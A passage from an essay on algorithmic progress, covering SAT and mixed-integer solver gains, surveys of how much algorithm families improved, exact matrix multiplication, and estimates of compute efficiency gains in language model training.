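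Lattner considers models strong at this kind of work. If there is a large backlog of known but unused techniques, models could bring large gains without inventing anything. But progress would slow once they had worked through the backlog.

Solvers for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which look for true and false values that make a logical formula true, also improved in bursts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) compared competition solvers on the same hardware and found that the best ones changed little between 2016 and 2018, then improved greatly in both 2019 and 2020. Someone who had measured only 2016 to 2018 might have concluded that solvers had little room left to improve.

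In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared algorithms and hardware more directly. They ran solvers from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999, and solvers from 1996–2003 on a computer from 2019. Out of 200 problems, the new solvers completed 77 to 106 on the old machine, and the old solvers completed 71 to 93 on the new machine. Two decades of better algorithms helped at least as much as two decades of better hardware. The result depends on the 15-minute time limit and on the set of problems, which they chose to be manageable for the old solvers but challenging for the new ones. It also counts solved problems, so it doesn't measure a speedup.

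### Many algorithms barely improved

Solvers became a popular example of progress because they improved so much. President Obama's science advisers used them in a 2010 report to argue that better algorithms had outpaced faster processors in many areas. Sherry and Thompson object that one such example can't represent algorithms in general. In their survey, about half the algorithm families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, often because a practical method replaced an impractically slow first one. For problems with a million items, 30% of families improved faster than hardware did.

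Improvements have also become rarer. In the 1970s, researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already be optimal, and in other families the easier improvements may already have been found. The survey counts only progress on exact methods, so it leaves out the many cases where an approximate answer is good enough.

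Whether the solver record applies to AI kernels depends on how much of the computation an algorithm can skip. Koch and colleagues list one mixed-integer problem for which the old solver examined 28,354 branches of possible solutions and the new one needed only one. Together with faster hardware, this cut the solving time from 32 hours to under 3 seconds. For another problem, the search shrank by a little more than half, and solving became 57 times as fast. If hardware accounts for a factor of 20 in both cases, better software sped up the first by a factor of about 2,200 and the second by about 3.

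An ordinary matrix multiplication has no branches to skip. Some methods need fewer operations, but Sherry and Thompson use one of the most famous, the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990, as an example of theoretical progress with no practical benefit. It requires so much extra work that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented it. AI kernels that must compute exactly the same matrix product or attention result probably belong with the families that see little practical progress from better algorithms.

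Compiler decisions are closer to the problems that solvers handle. Choosing the best set of functions to inline, for example, is a hard search over a huge number of combinations. But even a perfect choice can speed up a program only as much as inlining allows, which may be why Magellan gained just 0.61% even though it could write any rule.

AI developers have much more room to reduce computation if they don't require a new model to produce the same results as the old one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to train models that predict text equally well halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Researchers achieved this by changing the models and how they trained them, so the newer models did not compute the same thing as the older ones.

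Ho and colleagues count arithmetic operations instead of hours, so a faster kernel that performs the same operations doesn't affect their figure. The two kinds of progress multiply, so if new training methods halve the operations and new kernels perform them 1.2 times as fast, training takes 42% of the original time. Because people made the gains that Ho and colleagues measured, those gains show how much room there was for better algorithms but not how many such improvements language models can find. A model that finds them would also be doing more than code optimization, because it would change the computation itself and not just how long it takes.
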